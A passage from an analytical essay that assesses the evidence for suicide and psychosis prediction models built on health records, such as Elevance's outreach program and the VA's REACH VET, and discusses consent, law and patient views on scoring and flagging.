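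All of these patients were already psychotic. A forecast from records would reach people before that stage, when the evidence for treatment is much weaker. Prevention trials usually recruit people who have sought help for mild or brief psychotic symptoms. About 15% of these people develop psychosis within a year, according to a 2021 meta-analysis by Salazar de Pablo and colleagues. A Cochrane review by Bosnjak Kuharic and colleagues (2019) of 20 such trials, with 2,151 participants, found low-quality evidence that omega-3 supplements might prevent psychosis and no convincing evidence for any other treatment. In 2017, McGorry and colleagues had reported no benefit from omega-3 in a trial of 304 people. In their 2023 trial of 342 people, neither a more intensive talking therapy nor an antidepressant significantly improved remission.

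Even an effective treatment would help few of the people a records model flags. If a treatment halved the risk of psychosis, clinicians would need to treat about 13 people like those in the prevention trials to prevent one case within a year. They would need to treat about 105 of the 18-year-olds flagged by the Aetna model, whose risk was 1.9%. The other 104 would bear the side effects and inconvenience, and perhaps some harm from the label, without that benefit.

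Such a model might be better used to find people who are already psychotic but undiagnosed. Diagnosis often comes late, so some of the people diagnosed after the model scored them were probably already ill at the time. They could benefit from the kind of care provided in the Kane trial, but only a proper assessment could distinguish them from the others the model flags.

For suicide, the second premise has better support. AJMC (2025) describes a study at 19 primary care practices that screened patients for depression, assessed suicide risk and wrote safety plans. Suicide attempts and deaths within 90 days of a visit fell by 25%, from 6.0 to 4.5 per 10,000 patients. The practices identified patients through routine screening during visits, not a score from past records. They also introduced care for alcohol and drug use, according to *Effectiveness of integrating suicide care in primary care*,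 so the suicide measures may not account for all of the reduction.

Results for young people are mixed. In *Stratified Stepped-Care for Reducing Suicide Attempts and Self-Harm in Youth* (2026), a randomised trial, clinicians matched the intensity of treatment to each patient's assessed risk. UCLA Health reports that this lowered the risk of self-harm, which included both suicide attempts and self-injury without suicidal intent, by 54%. The groups did not differ significantly in suicide attempts alone, but attempts were rarer than expected in both groups, which made a difference harder to detect.

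### Whether records find people whom clinics miss

Kaiser Permanente's *Medical records, AI offer clues for spotting suicide risk* gives the third premise some of its best support. Researchers applied the Mental Health Research Network's model to the records of 1.6 million past intake appointments in Northern California. The highest-scoring 10% of appointments included nearly half of those followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days. Clinicians at intake appointments have often never met the patient, and many patients stop coming after one or two visits. Fewer than 1% of the high-scoring appointments preceded an attempt, but the score would give a new clinician information the patient might not volunteer.

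In other settings, the people with the highest scores are often those clinicians already worry about. The VA's original model relied partly on recent suicide attempts and psychiatric diagnoses. VA researchers studied 173,313 veterans with scores at or just below the threshold for a flag, and all but 77,625 had a suicide safety plan from the previous two years. A safety plan is a written list of warning signs, ways to cope and people to call. Staff would have little reason to write one for a patient they thought was safe, so clinicians had already recognised a danger in more than half of the group.

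A flag is most useful when it identifies someone new or prompts care that a known patient was not getting. Patients at high risk are not necessarily the ones likely to benefit. VA officials told GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, that future studies would examine aiming outreach at veterans who seemed to be drifting away from VA care. Those veterans may not have the highest risk scores, but a call might help them more.

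### The Elevance program

The most prominent insurer program began in 2018 at Anthem, now Elevance Health. Blue Cross Blue Shield's *Using data-driven insights to predict—and human connection to reduce—suicide attempts* describes how it works. A model searches two years of claims for hundreds of risk factors, including substance use, psychiatric admissions and earlier suicide attempts. It flags members whose risk of a suicide attempt or similar event in the next 12 months is at least 10%. These members then get calls from case managers and from peer specialists who have been through mental health crises themselves. In the case of one 14-year-old boy, the team first phoned his mother to ask for permission.

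Members may decline the program. Those who accept get help with a safety plan, a therapist or other services. Carelon Behavioral Health's *Case study* says some members receive further calls one, three and six months after finishing the program. The company originally offered it to members aged 12 to 26, then extended it to younger children and older adults. The *Case study* says the model tends to overestimate risk in members over 50 and underestimate it in those in their 30s and 40s.

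Anthem's first published result covered 124 members, 33 of whom had attempted suicide before joining the program. During and after five months in the program, 16 attempted suicide. The company called this a reduction of about 50% and expanded the program to more states.

A fall of that size could occur with no program at all. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% chance of attempting suicide in any year, whatever anyone does. About 100 will make an attempt in the first year. If an insurer then enrols those 100, about ten will make a new attempt the following year, an apparent reduction of 90%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency of people selected at an unusually bad time to do better afterwards. Anthem's model selects people partly because of recent crises, so they were likely to improve somewhat anyway.

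If the model is accurate, at least 12 of 124 members with a risk of 10% or more would attempt suicide in the following year without any help. Sixteen attempted suicide after joining the program, which is close to what the model might predict without it. This doesn't show that the program failed, because the members' average risk may have been well above 10% and Anthem did not say how long it followed them. Without a comparison group, the count is little evidence of whether the program helped.

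The analysis also left out anyone who did not stay in an Anthem plan long enough. This could exclude people for whom things had gone badly, such as members who died or who lost a job and the insurance that came with it.

Elevance Health's *Can Suicide Be Prevented with Predictive Analytics Model Data?* (2023) reports a stronger kind of result, a fall of more than 20% in "suicidal events" among adolescents and young adults engaged in the program, relative to control groups. By then 4,200 members were taking part. A control group can account for regression to the mean only if its members were at a similarly bad point and equally willing to accept help. Elevance does not appear to have published an evaluation that explains how it chose the controls, how many people it compared or how uncertain the estimate is.

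*How Elevance Health achieved a 20% drop in suicide rates*, a Becker's article, reported the same figure as a reduction in suicides, but the company had used the term "suicidal events", which could include attempts or hospital visits. Becker's also reported gross savings of nearly $12 million on behavioural care and nearly $5 million on physical care. These figures do not subtract the cost of the program, and they depend on the same unpublished comparison.

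### What REACH VET changed

The VA has published much better evidence about its program. By September 2021, its staff had tried to contact 99% of flagged veterans, and 89% of those attempts succeeded, according to McCarthy.

McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, designed their study to account for regression to the mean. They ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the program existed, and compared the 36,604 veterans it would have flagged with 40,816 whom the program flagged in 2017 and 2018. For each person, they measured the change from the six months before the flag to the six months after. They also measured the change among veterans just below the threshold in each period, to remove trends that affected high-risk patients generally.

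| Change in the share with a recorded suicide attempt | Top 0.1% of risk | Just below the threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program existed | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| With the program | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

There was a fall of ten percentage points after REACH VET began, but similar veterans without the program also had a fall of seven points. Comparing the two changes gave an estimated effect of two points, which rose to five after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The direction is encouraging, but an estimate that more than doubles after such a basic adjustment is not precise. Flagged veterans also had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits, missed fewer appointments and were more likely to get a new safety plan.

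The researchers found no effect on deaths. In the six months after a flag, 84 of 30,288 veterans in the program died by suicide (0.28%), compared with 92 of 36,602 in the earlier group (0.25%). *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) extended the analysis to 266,246 observations and up to two years of follow-up, and also found no benefit. At two years the estimated rate of suicide was 8% lower with the program, but the data were compatible with anything from a 32% reduction to a 24% increase. Detecting a 10% difference over one year would take about 1.4 million patients. The program may therefore prevent some deaths, but no published result shows that it does. Shulkin told Government Executive that research had shown the program "saving veterans lives", which goes beyond the evidence.

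The 0.1% threshold also limits what the program could achieve. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*, recalculated the scores for five months of 2018. An average of 179 VA patients died by suicide each month, of whom only three or four were in the flagged group. If outreach had prevented all three or four deaths, the monthly total would have fallen by about 2%. Harvard researcher Ronald Kessler, who helped build the original model, told Government Executive that, for the same money, a different model applied to recently hospitalised veterans would reach three times as many of those who die by suicide.

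The VA revised the REACH VET model in 2025 after criticism that the original overlooked women. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* reports that the original gave extra weight to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male", but to no group of women. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports that version 2.0 identifies more cases and performs equitably across demographic groups. Those are improvements in prediction, but no evaluation of what happens to veterans flagged by the new version appears to have been published. A VA official told Congress in September 2025 that REACH VET was reducing suicide attempts, but the published support for that claim came from the original model.

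### Trials of outreach and alerts

Only random assignment can fully separate the effect of outreach from differences between the people who receive it and those who don't. In *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*, Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022) randomised 18,882 patients at four American health systems who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine questionnaire. Because the questionnaire identified the patients, the trial did not test a prediction model, but it closely resembled what happens after a model flags someone. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, the trial's protocol, describes how a computer found the patients in health records and assigned them to a group before anyone asked whether they wanted help. Staff then contacted those assigned to outreach, mainly through online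 messages.

*SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory, 2022) describes a trial that compared three groups. One group got usual care. Another got usual care plus an offer of care management, in which staff checked on their suicide risk and helped them keep up with treatment. The third was offered online training in four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to handle intense emotions. Over 18 months, 3.1% of the usual-care group harmed themselves or died by suicide, compared with 3.3% of those offered care management and 3.9% of those offered skills training.

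Care management made no significant difference. The rate of self-harm was 29% higher with the offer of skills training (confidence interval 2% to 64% higher). This result only just reached statistical significance, and the increases were not significant for severe self-harm alone or under a broader definition of self-harm. The finding doesn't show that such training is generally dangerous, but an inexpensive, well-meant message to people who did not ask for it can fail to help, and planners can't assume that it is harmless.

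Only 31% of patients offered care management and 39% of those offered skills training actively engaged. Patients who declined had the lowest rates of self-harm, and those who started but left within three months had the highest. Simon told the Collaboratory that staff should stop contacting a patient who finds the outreach unhelpful. Elevance's comparison needs more explanation because, as these differences show, people who engage, decline or drop out can have quite different risks for reasons unrelated to the help itself. A comparison that starts with engaged members could therefore make the help look more or less effective than it is.

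The trial tested low-intensity help, and the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* notes that all the patients already had access to specialist care. Simon and colleagues, quoted in Psychiatric News (2022), wrote that their findings "do not argue against systematic efforts to identify and address suicide risk". That is fair, but the trial provided no evidence of benefit, which the fourth premise needs.

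Alerting the clinician avoids sending the patient an unexpected message. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of alert at neurology clinics in Vanderbilt's health system, where staff did not routinely ask about suicide. A suicide risk model flagged 596 of 7,732 visits. At about half of these, a pop-up interrupted the clinician's work. At the rest, the patient's electronic chart showed a small notice that the clinician could overlook. Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk at 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% with the notice. They documented an assessment at 22% of the pop-up visits, compared with 8% of visits in the same clinics a year earlier.

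The pop-up clearly changed what clinicians did. The trial couldn't show whether it helped patients, because it had no group without an alert and was too small to measure an effect on suicide attempts. The records showed no attempts in either group in the 30 days after a visit, although the model had given these patients an average risk of just over 3%, which implies about 19 attempts among 561 people. The conversations can't explain why there were none, since clinicians rarely had them in the group with the passive notice. More likely, the scores were far too high for neurology patients, or the records missed some attempts.

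The trial designed by Stumbo and colleagues should provide a more direct answer. It introduces the network's model at clinics in a random order and compares suicide attempts within 90 and 180 days of visits made before and after the model's introduction. The researchers expected to finish enrolling patients in July 2025, but no results appear to be available yet.

### When services have no room

A health system can limit its alerts to the number its staff can handle. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* (Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues, 2020) estimated that flagging the top 5% of scores at Kaiser Permanente Northern California would produce a median of 162 alerts a day, compared with 14 for the top 1% and four for the top 0.5%. The stricter thresholds are manageable because they leave out most of the people at risk. The VA flags only one patient in 1,000, yet some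 of its coordinators have told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams make it hard to follow up with veterans who don't respond.

If a clinic is already full, a flag mainly changes the order of the queue. Suppose Nora's local clinic can see ten new patients a week and has 40 waiting. Moving her to the front because of a flag makes someone who asked for help wait longer. This does good overall only if the score is better than the clinic's existing method at identifying who needs care soonest. If the clinic can't see Nora for months, she and her family learn of a danger from the call but can do little about it.

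The moral argument for acting on a warning then becomes an argument about how to spend money. An organisation that can't treat the people it has already flagged, but spends its budget on flagging more, is choosing to collect more warnings it can't act on.

### The Wilson and Jungner criteria

Public health has a long-established test of whether a screening program is justified, the ten criteria in Wilson and Jungner's 1968 report for the World Health Organization, *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*. The table applies these criteria to suicide models and to forecasts of a first diagnosis of severe mental illness.

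| Criterion | Suicide risk | First diagnosis of severe mental illness |
|---|---|---|
| The condition is an important health problem | Met | Met |
| There is an accepted treatment | Partly met: some care reduces attempts, but light outreach did not | Met for people already ill; not for prevention |
| Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available | Varies by health system | Varies by health system |
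| There is a recognisable early stage | Partly met: some people have no warning signs or hide them | Partly met: early signs resemble common problems |
| There is a suitable test | Not met for the general population; closer in high-risk groups | Not met |
| The test is acceptable to the population | Unclear: many people do not know about the scores | Unclear |
| The course of the condition is well understood | Partly met: risk can change within days | Partly met: most people with early signs never become psychotic |
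| There is an agreed policy on whom to treat | Not met | Not met |
| The cost is reasonable compared with other care | Uncertain | No good evidence |
| Screening is a continuing process | Met where scores are updated regularly | Could be met |

In practice, programs disagree about whom to treat. The VA flags the top 0.1% of patients at each hospital, Elevance flags members with a 10% risk over a year, and Vanderbilt's trial used a 2% risk over 30 days. A person could qualify under any one of these rules without meeting the others.

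Supporters can object that Wilson and Jungner had physical diseases in mind, and that a suicide score is often used to prioritize existing patients. This objection is strong for the later program that Hsin and colleagues describe in Northern California, where a flag prompts the clinician to ask questions at an appointment the patient has already made. It is much weaker when an insurer phones members who have not asked for care, or when a model searches the records of healthy 18-year-olds. Those programs are a form of screening and should meet the same standard as other screening programs.

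Developers have put most of their effort into the fifth criterion, the quality of the test. A perfect model would meet that criterion, but the organisation would still have to decide what to offer the people the model flagged, and find out whether they had wanted anyone to examine their records.

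## Consent: who may use the records, and who may be told

When Nora told her family doctor that she could not sleep, she expected the doctor to write it down and probably knew that the insurer would get a bill. She had no reason to expect that a computer would combine the visit with a prescription and a panic attack to estimate her chance of attempting suicide. *Informed consent* to that use would require someone to explain what the estimate was for, who would see it and what might happen as a result. Nora would have to understand the explanation, be free to refuse without losing any care, and agree.

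Organisations often rely on something weaker than consent. They may give notice, such as a leaflet saying that the clinic uses records to improve care, which informs patients but offers no choice. They may offer an opt-out and treat silence as agreement, even from someone who never saw the leaflet. Or they may rely on legal permission, which can exist even if the patient doesn't know about the use. American patients usually sign a privacy form on their first visit to a clinic and could easily mistake it for consent, but the signature generally confirms only that they received the clinic's privacy notice.

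### Whether one agreement covers the next

If Nora let researchers train a model on her records, her file would be one among millions and would barely affect the model. But a score is a new statement about her, which she may not want anyone to make. Recording a flag shares that statement with other people, and Nora and possibly her mother would learn of it through outreach. So agreeing to or refusing one of these acts doesn't imply the same choice about the next. For example, Nora could keep her records out of the training data and still want a score, just as patients take medicines whose trials they never joined.

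A nurse who phones to offer Nora help is asking for her consent only to that help. By then the insurer has calculated her score, recorded the flag and shown it to the nurse. Elevance's members can decline its program, but only after the company has picked them out.

Asking patients to sign a consent form for every risk calculation would be impractical. Doctors routinely estimate a patient's risk of heart disease from the chart, and few people would call that a breach of trust. The comparison with predicting mental illness is fair when the patient has come for care and the doctor explains the result. *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm* (Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues, 2022) describes two pilot programs for which the comparison is weaker. Staff at Kaiser Permanente Washington and HealthPartners asked flagged patients about suicide but, by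 design, did not mention the model. Because these patients didn't know about the score, they couldn't object to it, although they could decline to answer the questions.

### What the law allows

The main American rule is the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which binds insurers, most health care providers and the contractors who handle records for them. All of them need a patient's written authorization for many uses, but not for treatment, payment or "health care operations". The original rule, issued in 2000, would have made doctors and hospitals obtain consent for these uses too. The government made that consent optional in 2002, before most organisations had to comply.

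The operations category includes population-based activities to improve health or reduce costs, case management, and contacting patients about treatment alternatives. A hospital that scores its own patients so that clinicians can assess them can probably rely on the permission for treatment. An insurer doesn't treat anyone, but a program like Elevance's appears to count as case management.

Training can also count as operations if an organisation is mainly trying to improve its own services. Research normally requires authorization, but an ethics or privacy board can waive it if the risk to privacy is minimal and the study could not practicably go ahead otherwise. Boards commonly grant such waivers for large studies of past records. For example, the ethics board at Mass General Brigham waived consent for *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model that forecasts the course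 of intensive care patients. HIPAA does not restrict the use of properly de-identified data.

HIPAA gives stronger protection to psychotherapy notes, which a therapist keeps apart from the rest of the file, but not to the mental health diagnoses, prescriptions and ordinary clinical notes that prediction models use. Separate federal rules require consent before addiction treatment programs share their records, though since 2024 patients can consent once to all future uses for treatment, payment and health care operations. Some states have stricter laws.

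A patient may ask a provider to restrict other uses, and the provider may refuse. But if the patient has paid for care in full and asks the provider not to tell the insurer about it, the provider must generally comply. Nora's mother pays the counsellor in cash, which is her family's most dependable way to keep information out of an insurer's model. Only people who can afford to pay for care themselves have this option.

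The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in 2016 and Britain kept in its own version, forbids the processing of health data unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception. Others cover preventive medicine, diagnosis, care and the management of health services, provided that someone bound by professional secrecy is responsible for the processing. There are also exceptions for public health and for research with safeguards.

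An organisation also needs a general legal basis for using the data, which need not be consent even when people have agreed to take part. The University of Glasgow, for example, tells participants in Net4Health, a study of adolescents' health and relationships, that its legal basis is "public task", meaning a public body's duty to carry out research.

| Act | When HIPAA permits it without authorization | When the GDPR permits it without consent |
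|---|---|---|
| Training | For internal improvement, for research with a waiver, or with de-identified data | For research with safeguards |
| Scoring | For treatment or operations | For care or the management of a health service |
| Flagging | For the same purposes, usually with limits on what staff outside treatment may see | For the same purposes, under professional secrecy |
| Outreach | To the patient; with more limits, to relatives | To the patient; national law largely decides about relatives |

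For a health service that scores its own patients, the two systems therefore lead to similar results. The GDPR is stricter in other respects. It generally requires an organisation to tell people how it uses their data, gives them a right to object in many circumstances, and restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects. A flag that prompts a clinician to ask questions probably isn't such a decision. A private insurer that wanted to score its members for outreach would find it harder to qualify for the exception for care, and might well need their explicit consent.

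The European Union is also moving towards an opt-out system for research. Its European Health Data Space Regulation came into force in March 2025. From March 2029 it is due to let researchers and companies apply to use health records for purposes that include training algorithms. They will not need patients' consent, but patients will have a right to opt out.

### Foresight

The largest dispute about training without consent concerns Foresight, a model developed in England that predicts health events in general rather than psychiatric ones specifically. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the records covered more than ten billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, including admissions, diagnoses and medications. The model works like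 autocomplete, using the past events in a medical history to predict the next one.

The researchers hoped to find groups of patients who might benefit from earlier care. The British Heart Foundation's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* gives hospitalisation, heart attacks and new diagnoses as examples of what the model might predict. Psychiatric uses seem plausible, since King's College London reports that researchers had tried an earlier version at two hospital trusts, one of which, South London and Maudsley, provides mental health care.

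The dispute was about records from general practitioners (GPs). *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026) explains that each practice is legally responsible for its patients' records and decides what to share. During the pandemic, practices had supplied coded records to the National Health Service (NHS) for work on Covid-19. In June 2025, a few weeks after the project was publicised, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said it had not known that these records were being used to train Foresight. It asked NHS England, which ran the health service, to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator. *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (Digital Health News, 2025) reports that NHS England agreed to pause the work while its data protection officer carried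 out a review.

Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the Royal College, said in Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* that patients must be able to trust that nobody uses their data "beyond what they've given permission for". Patients had not given individual permission for the Covid research either. Their doctors had handed over records in an emergency for a stated purpose, and the complaint was about function creep, the later use of data for purposes beyond the one that justified collecting it.

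NHS England replied that Foresight came under a data-sharing agreement that a GP advisory group had reviewed. The campaign group medConfidential disputes that this was enough. Its complaint to the regulator, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), points out that the advisory group discussed the agreement in 2020 and 2021, before work on Foresight began in 2023. The agreement covered research on Covid-19 and heart disease, and the charity Health Data Research UK approved individual projects under it. medConfidential found no mention of Foresight in the minutes of NHS England's own advisers.

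Both accounts can be true, because the doctors' representatives could have reviewed a broad agreement without hearing about a model proposed under it two years later. According to medConfidential, NHS England sent the charity's other pending projects to its own advisory group after the dispute began, and the group did not support most of them. That suggests the two routes had different standards.

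Whether Foresight was Covid research is also debatable. The British Heart Foundation said the model was restricted to Covid-related research, and NHS England described its aim as predicting health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic". But that description could cover almost any illness since 2020, and a heart attack is not an obvious example of a Covid outcome unless the researchers were studying a link between the two.

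Patients who had objected to research were not necessarily left out. The Covid collection excluded people who had registered an opt-out with their own GP. England also has a national opt-out from the use of confidential records for research and planning, but NHS England did not apply it to this collection because of an exemption for the pandemic. The campaigners accept that exemption for Covid work. If Foresight was not Covid work, the researchers may have used the records of people who had opted out. Removing names does not resolve this, because the regulator's guidance still treats records as personal data when a code has replaced the person's identity.

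The project does not appear to have resumed. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that NHS England's page still describes it as paused, and that the researchers posted a preprint about the model in August 2026. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the preprint contains no results from the secure system because the team had not asked for any to be checked for release before the pause. medConfidential also writes that the investigation's report seems not to be public. ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when someone requested it.

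According to medConfidential, the government loosened the rule behind the dispute in 2026 by issuing a new direction that allows the use of the Covid GP records for other purposes. A future Foresight might therefore have clear legal permission, but that would not mean that patients or their doctors had known about the first one.

### The case for not asking

Supporters of projects like Foresight have a reasonable argument for going ahead without individual consent. The health service already holds the data, so nobody has to provide new information. The purpose is to prevent illness. And people who actively agreed would differ from everyone else, so a model built only on their records would work worse for the groups who were missing.

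The argument that the data are already held is strongest when the records are used to train a model, because researchers who work with de-identified records in a secure system learn nothing about Nora in particular. Some patients see scoring in the same way, and a few whom Yarborough and colleagues interviewed assumed that their health system was already doing it. But a score is information that nobody held before. The insurer that holds Nora's pharmacy claims is no more entitled to estimate her chance of suicide than a bank that holds her statements is to estimate her chance of divorce.

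A good purpose does not remove the need to ask for consent. Doctors treat unconscious patients without it because they can't ask them and delay could be fatal, but a health system that plans a prediction program over several years has time to ask. The purpose also has to be achievable. There is still no good evidence that phoning flagged people prevents suicide or psychosis, so someone may share the goal but doubt that the program will advance it.

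The argument about bias is better supported. Kho and colleagues reviewed 17 studies in 2009 in which researchers had sought consent to use medical records. About two-thirds of patients agreed. They differed from the others in age, sex, health and other characteristics, but not in a consistent direction, so researchers could not easily correct for the difference. Kaiser Permanente Washington surveyed members about adding financial and court records to its suicide model. Fewer than one in ten of those invited answered, and not all of those who answered were willing. Although answering a survey is different from giving consent, a model built only from the records of such a small, self-selected group would be poor.

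An opt-out loses far fewer people. medConfidential's *The new Health Data Research Service could be good* (2026) puts the share of English patients with an opt-out at 2% to 5%, and argues that a project which fails without their records would have failed anyway. This argument is incomplete, because people who opt out might have unusual health histories. Suppose 5% of the 10,000 18-year-olds in the earlier example opted out, and their risk of severe mental illness was three times everyone else's. The training data would then lack about nine of the 67 future cases. This would matter, but the researchers would still have the other 58.

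Using everyone's records does not guarantee fairness, although the British Heart Foundation said that data on the whole population would allow "unbiased predictions". People who struggle to get care leave thin records, even when researchers include everyone. The suicide models worked poorly for Black patients even though no one had opted out.

Failing to ask patients for consent can also lead them to opt out of sharing their records. In September 2026 a British health minister, James Frith, told members of Parliament that about 60,000 more patients had opted out of sharing NHS data in four months. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*, reports that Frith blamed mistrust of Palantir, an American company that supplies the NHS with data software. Foresight did not cause these opt-outs, but people who distrust one use of their records may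 withdraw them from every use the opt-out covers.

Above all, the argument about bias applies to training a model, not to scoring people with it. If Nora refuses to be scored, the model works just as well for everyone else. There is a good case for training models on de-identified records without individual consent, provided that the public can see what researchers are doing and that objections count, but that case gives an insurer no reason to score people who don't want to be scored.

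### What patients say

In 2020, Yarborough and colleagues interviewed 62 patients about predicting suicide risk from records. Most of them had reported suicidal thoughts or had been flagged by a model. Forty-two reacted favourably to the idea, 12 were ambivalent and eight were opposed. Many saw no difference between using a psychiatric diagnosis to predict suicide and using smoking to predict cancer, and some thought preventing suicide was a moral duty.

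The patients worried mostly about what would happen next. Without prompting, 13 people said that contact about suicide risk might cause anxiety or suicidal thoughts. Thirteen feared forced treatment or legal consequences, and only one person raised both concerns. Some had been through an involuntary admission or a police visit to their home. One person's first question was "what are you going to do to me?" A promise to keep the data secure would not address these worries.

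The interviews can't show how people feel about having been scored without their knowledge. Patients at the two pilot sites usually did not know that a model had flagged them, so interviewers asked about recent conversations in which suicide might have come up. Of the 146 people invited, 84 did not take part, mostly because they didn't answer or return calls. People who distrust their health system may be especially likely to ignore calls from its researchers.

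The Kaiser survey about financial and court records, *Acceptability of linking individual credit, financial, and public records data* (Penfold, Yoo and colleagues, 2024), used a choice experiment to find out which terms mattered most to people in deciding whether to agree. Each person chose from 12 sets of imaginary programs that differed in the type of data, the detail in an alert, who received it and how often the program asked permission. About 65% of people were willing to link outside data, while about 35% strongly preferred to use health records only.

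Trust in Kaiser was the strongest predictor of which group a person was in. Among those who answered the question, 68% of the willing group trusted Kaiser at least a fair amount with the outside data, compared with 3% of the other group. People with experience of mental illness or attempted suicide, their own or someone else's, were more common in the willing group, although the researchers had expected them to be more guarded.

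Both groups preferred a program that asked permission every time it used the data, and both liked a single, permanent permission least. Both also disliked alerts that went to an emergency contact as well as the doctor, and the more private group disliked them much more. That group most wanted the alert to go to the patient, while the willing group preferred the doctor. Penfold and colleagues nevertheless suggest notifying only the doctor, which would suit the majority but go against the preference of the more private third.

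For *Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers*, Dayal, Yang and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine young people and one caregiver in Baltimore, and read them a story in which a model flags an adolescent without the adolescent's knowledge. Participants liked the idea that a model could identify someone who was afraid to speak up, but thought explicit consent essential. They also objected to clinicians who override a patient's reason for coming. One said that a doctor who spent a visit for a twisted ankle asking about depression would seem not to be listening.

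Ten interviews can show what people care about but not how common their views are. The young people's average age was 22.8, so the study contains little about minors, and part of the recruitment excluded adolescents who had reported suicidal thoughts in an earlier study. These studies suggest that most patients who respond accept prediction in principle and want control over how it happens. Treating that acceptance as consent while ignoring the wish for control would be a mistake.

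### The wish not to know

Some people would rather not learn their risk. The Council of Europe's 1997 Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine requires the countries that have ratified it to respect this wish, with some exceptions. Britain, Germany and the United States have not ratified it. The wish not to know is most familiar from genetics. Most people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disorder, decide against the test that would tell them whether they will develop it.

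Mantell, Baumeister and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes towards Risk Prediction in a Help Seeking Population*, asked 269 people making their first visit to German centres for the early detection of mental disorders whether they would use a method that could predict which diseases they would get. About 49% would, 35% would not, 10% would under certain conditions and 6% were undecided. The question was hypothetical and covered physical illness too, but psychiatric services might one day offer such forecasts to these people.

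Some people wanted a forecast because it would give them control, letting them change their habits or plan their lives. Others also wanted control but did not want a forecast, because they thought it would dominate their plans. One person feared "just waiting to become ill". Most of those who set conditions said their choice depended on the disease and on whether doctors could treat it. A forecast of psychosis would meet the treatment condition poorly, since no treatment has been convincingly shown to prevent psychosis.

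If nurses phoned all 2,015 of the 18-year-olds flagged in the earlier example, and 35% would rather not have known, about 700 people would receive unwelcome news. Only about 13 of them would be diagnosed with a severe mental illness within the year. Unlike people who take a Huntington's test, the 700 would have received a frightening forecast that was probably wrong.

To respect people's wish not to know their risk, the organisation has to ask everyone before it calculates any scores. If a nurse called only flagged people to ask whether they wanted to know, they could infer from the call that they had been flagged. An insurer could ask when members renew their coverage each year, and could also ask then whom it should contact. Kaiser's members preferred to be asked every time, but they liked an annual request much better than a single permanent one.

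Not telling patients about a flag isn't a complete solution either, because HIPAA generally gives them a right to see the records that an organisation uses to make decisions about them, and those would usually include the flag. Nora might find hers on the clinic's website one evening, with nobody there to explain it.

Suicide risk is a partial exception. A clinician can ask a patient about suicidal thoughts without mentioning a score, and the question tells the patient little about their predicted risk. If the answers reveal an immediate danger, the clinician has to act, even if the patient would rather not know the prediction. That duty comes from the patient's answers, not from the model's prediction, which is wrong for most of the patients it flags.

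### Minors and their parents

Parents usually consent to a child's medical care and can see the child's records. But many American states let minors seek some mental health care by themselves. In California they can from age 12, if the clinician thinks them mature enough, and in Washington State from 13. HIPAA generally gives the minor control over information about that care, although state law can allow or forbid a clinician to tell the parents. In England, a child under 16 can consent to treatment if they understand it well enough.

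A risk score can undermine these rules because it may combine visits that a parent arranged with visits the parent does not know about. Even if an insurer calls the parent without mentioning any particular visit, the parent may ask what prompted the call, and the child may have to answer.

American medical bodies advise against testing children for genetic diseases that begin in adulthood, unless treatment in childhood would help, so that the child can decide later whether to know. By the same reasoning, an insurer should not tell Nora's mother that Nora may develop schizophrenia, since there is no proven way to prevent it and her mother could not forget the news. This reasoning doesn't rule out a warning about suicide, since help now may make a difference.

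The clinicians in Dayal and colleagues' study expected that deciding whom to tell about a flag would be difficult. They said some young patients would not want their parents to know, and some parents had a poor opinion of mental health care. One clinician described patients with disabilities whose relatives help them bathe and dress, and for whom keeping something private may be one of the few things they control. A young participant warned that approaching a family clumsily could put the patient in an unsafe situation.

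The 14-year-old whom Anthem's model flagged is a hard case for all these reasons. According to Blue Cross Blue Shield's account, he was a transgender boy with depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. The company phoned his mother for permission to enrol him, then helped him write a safety plan and connected him with therapy and resources on gender identity. He later reported feeling empowered and hopeful. It is unclear from the account whether anyone spoke to him before the company phoned his mother.

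There were good reasons to call the mother. She probably had the legal authority to decide, and may already have known about his difficulties. A parent can lock away medicines and firearms, take a child to appointments and notice when things get worse. Most families would understandably be alarmed by the obvious alternative, a stranger from an insurance company phoning a 14-year-old about suicide without telling his parents.

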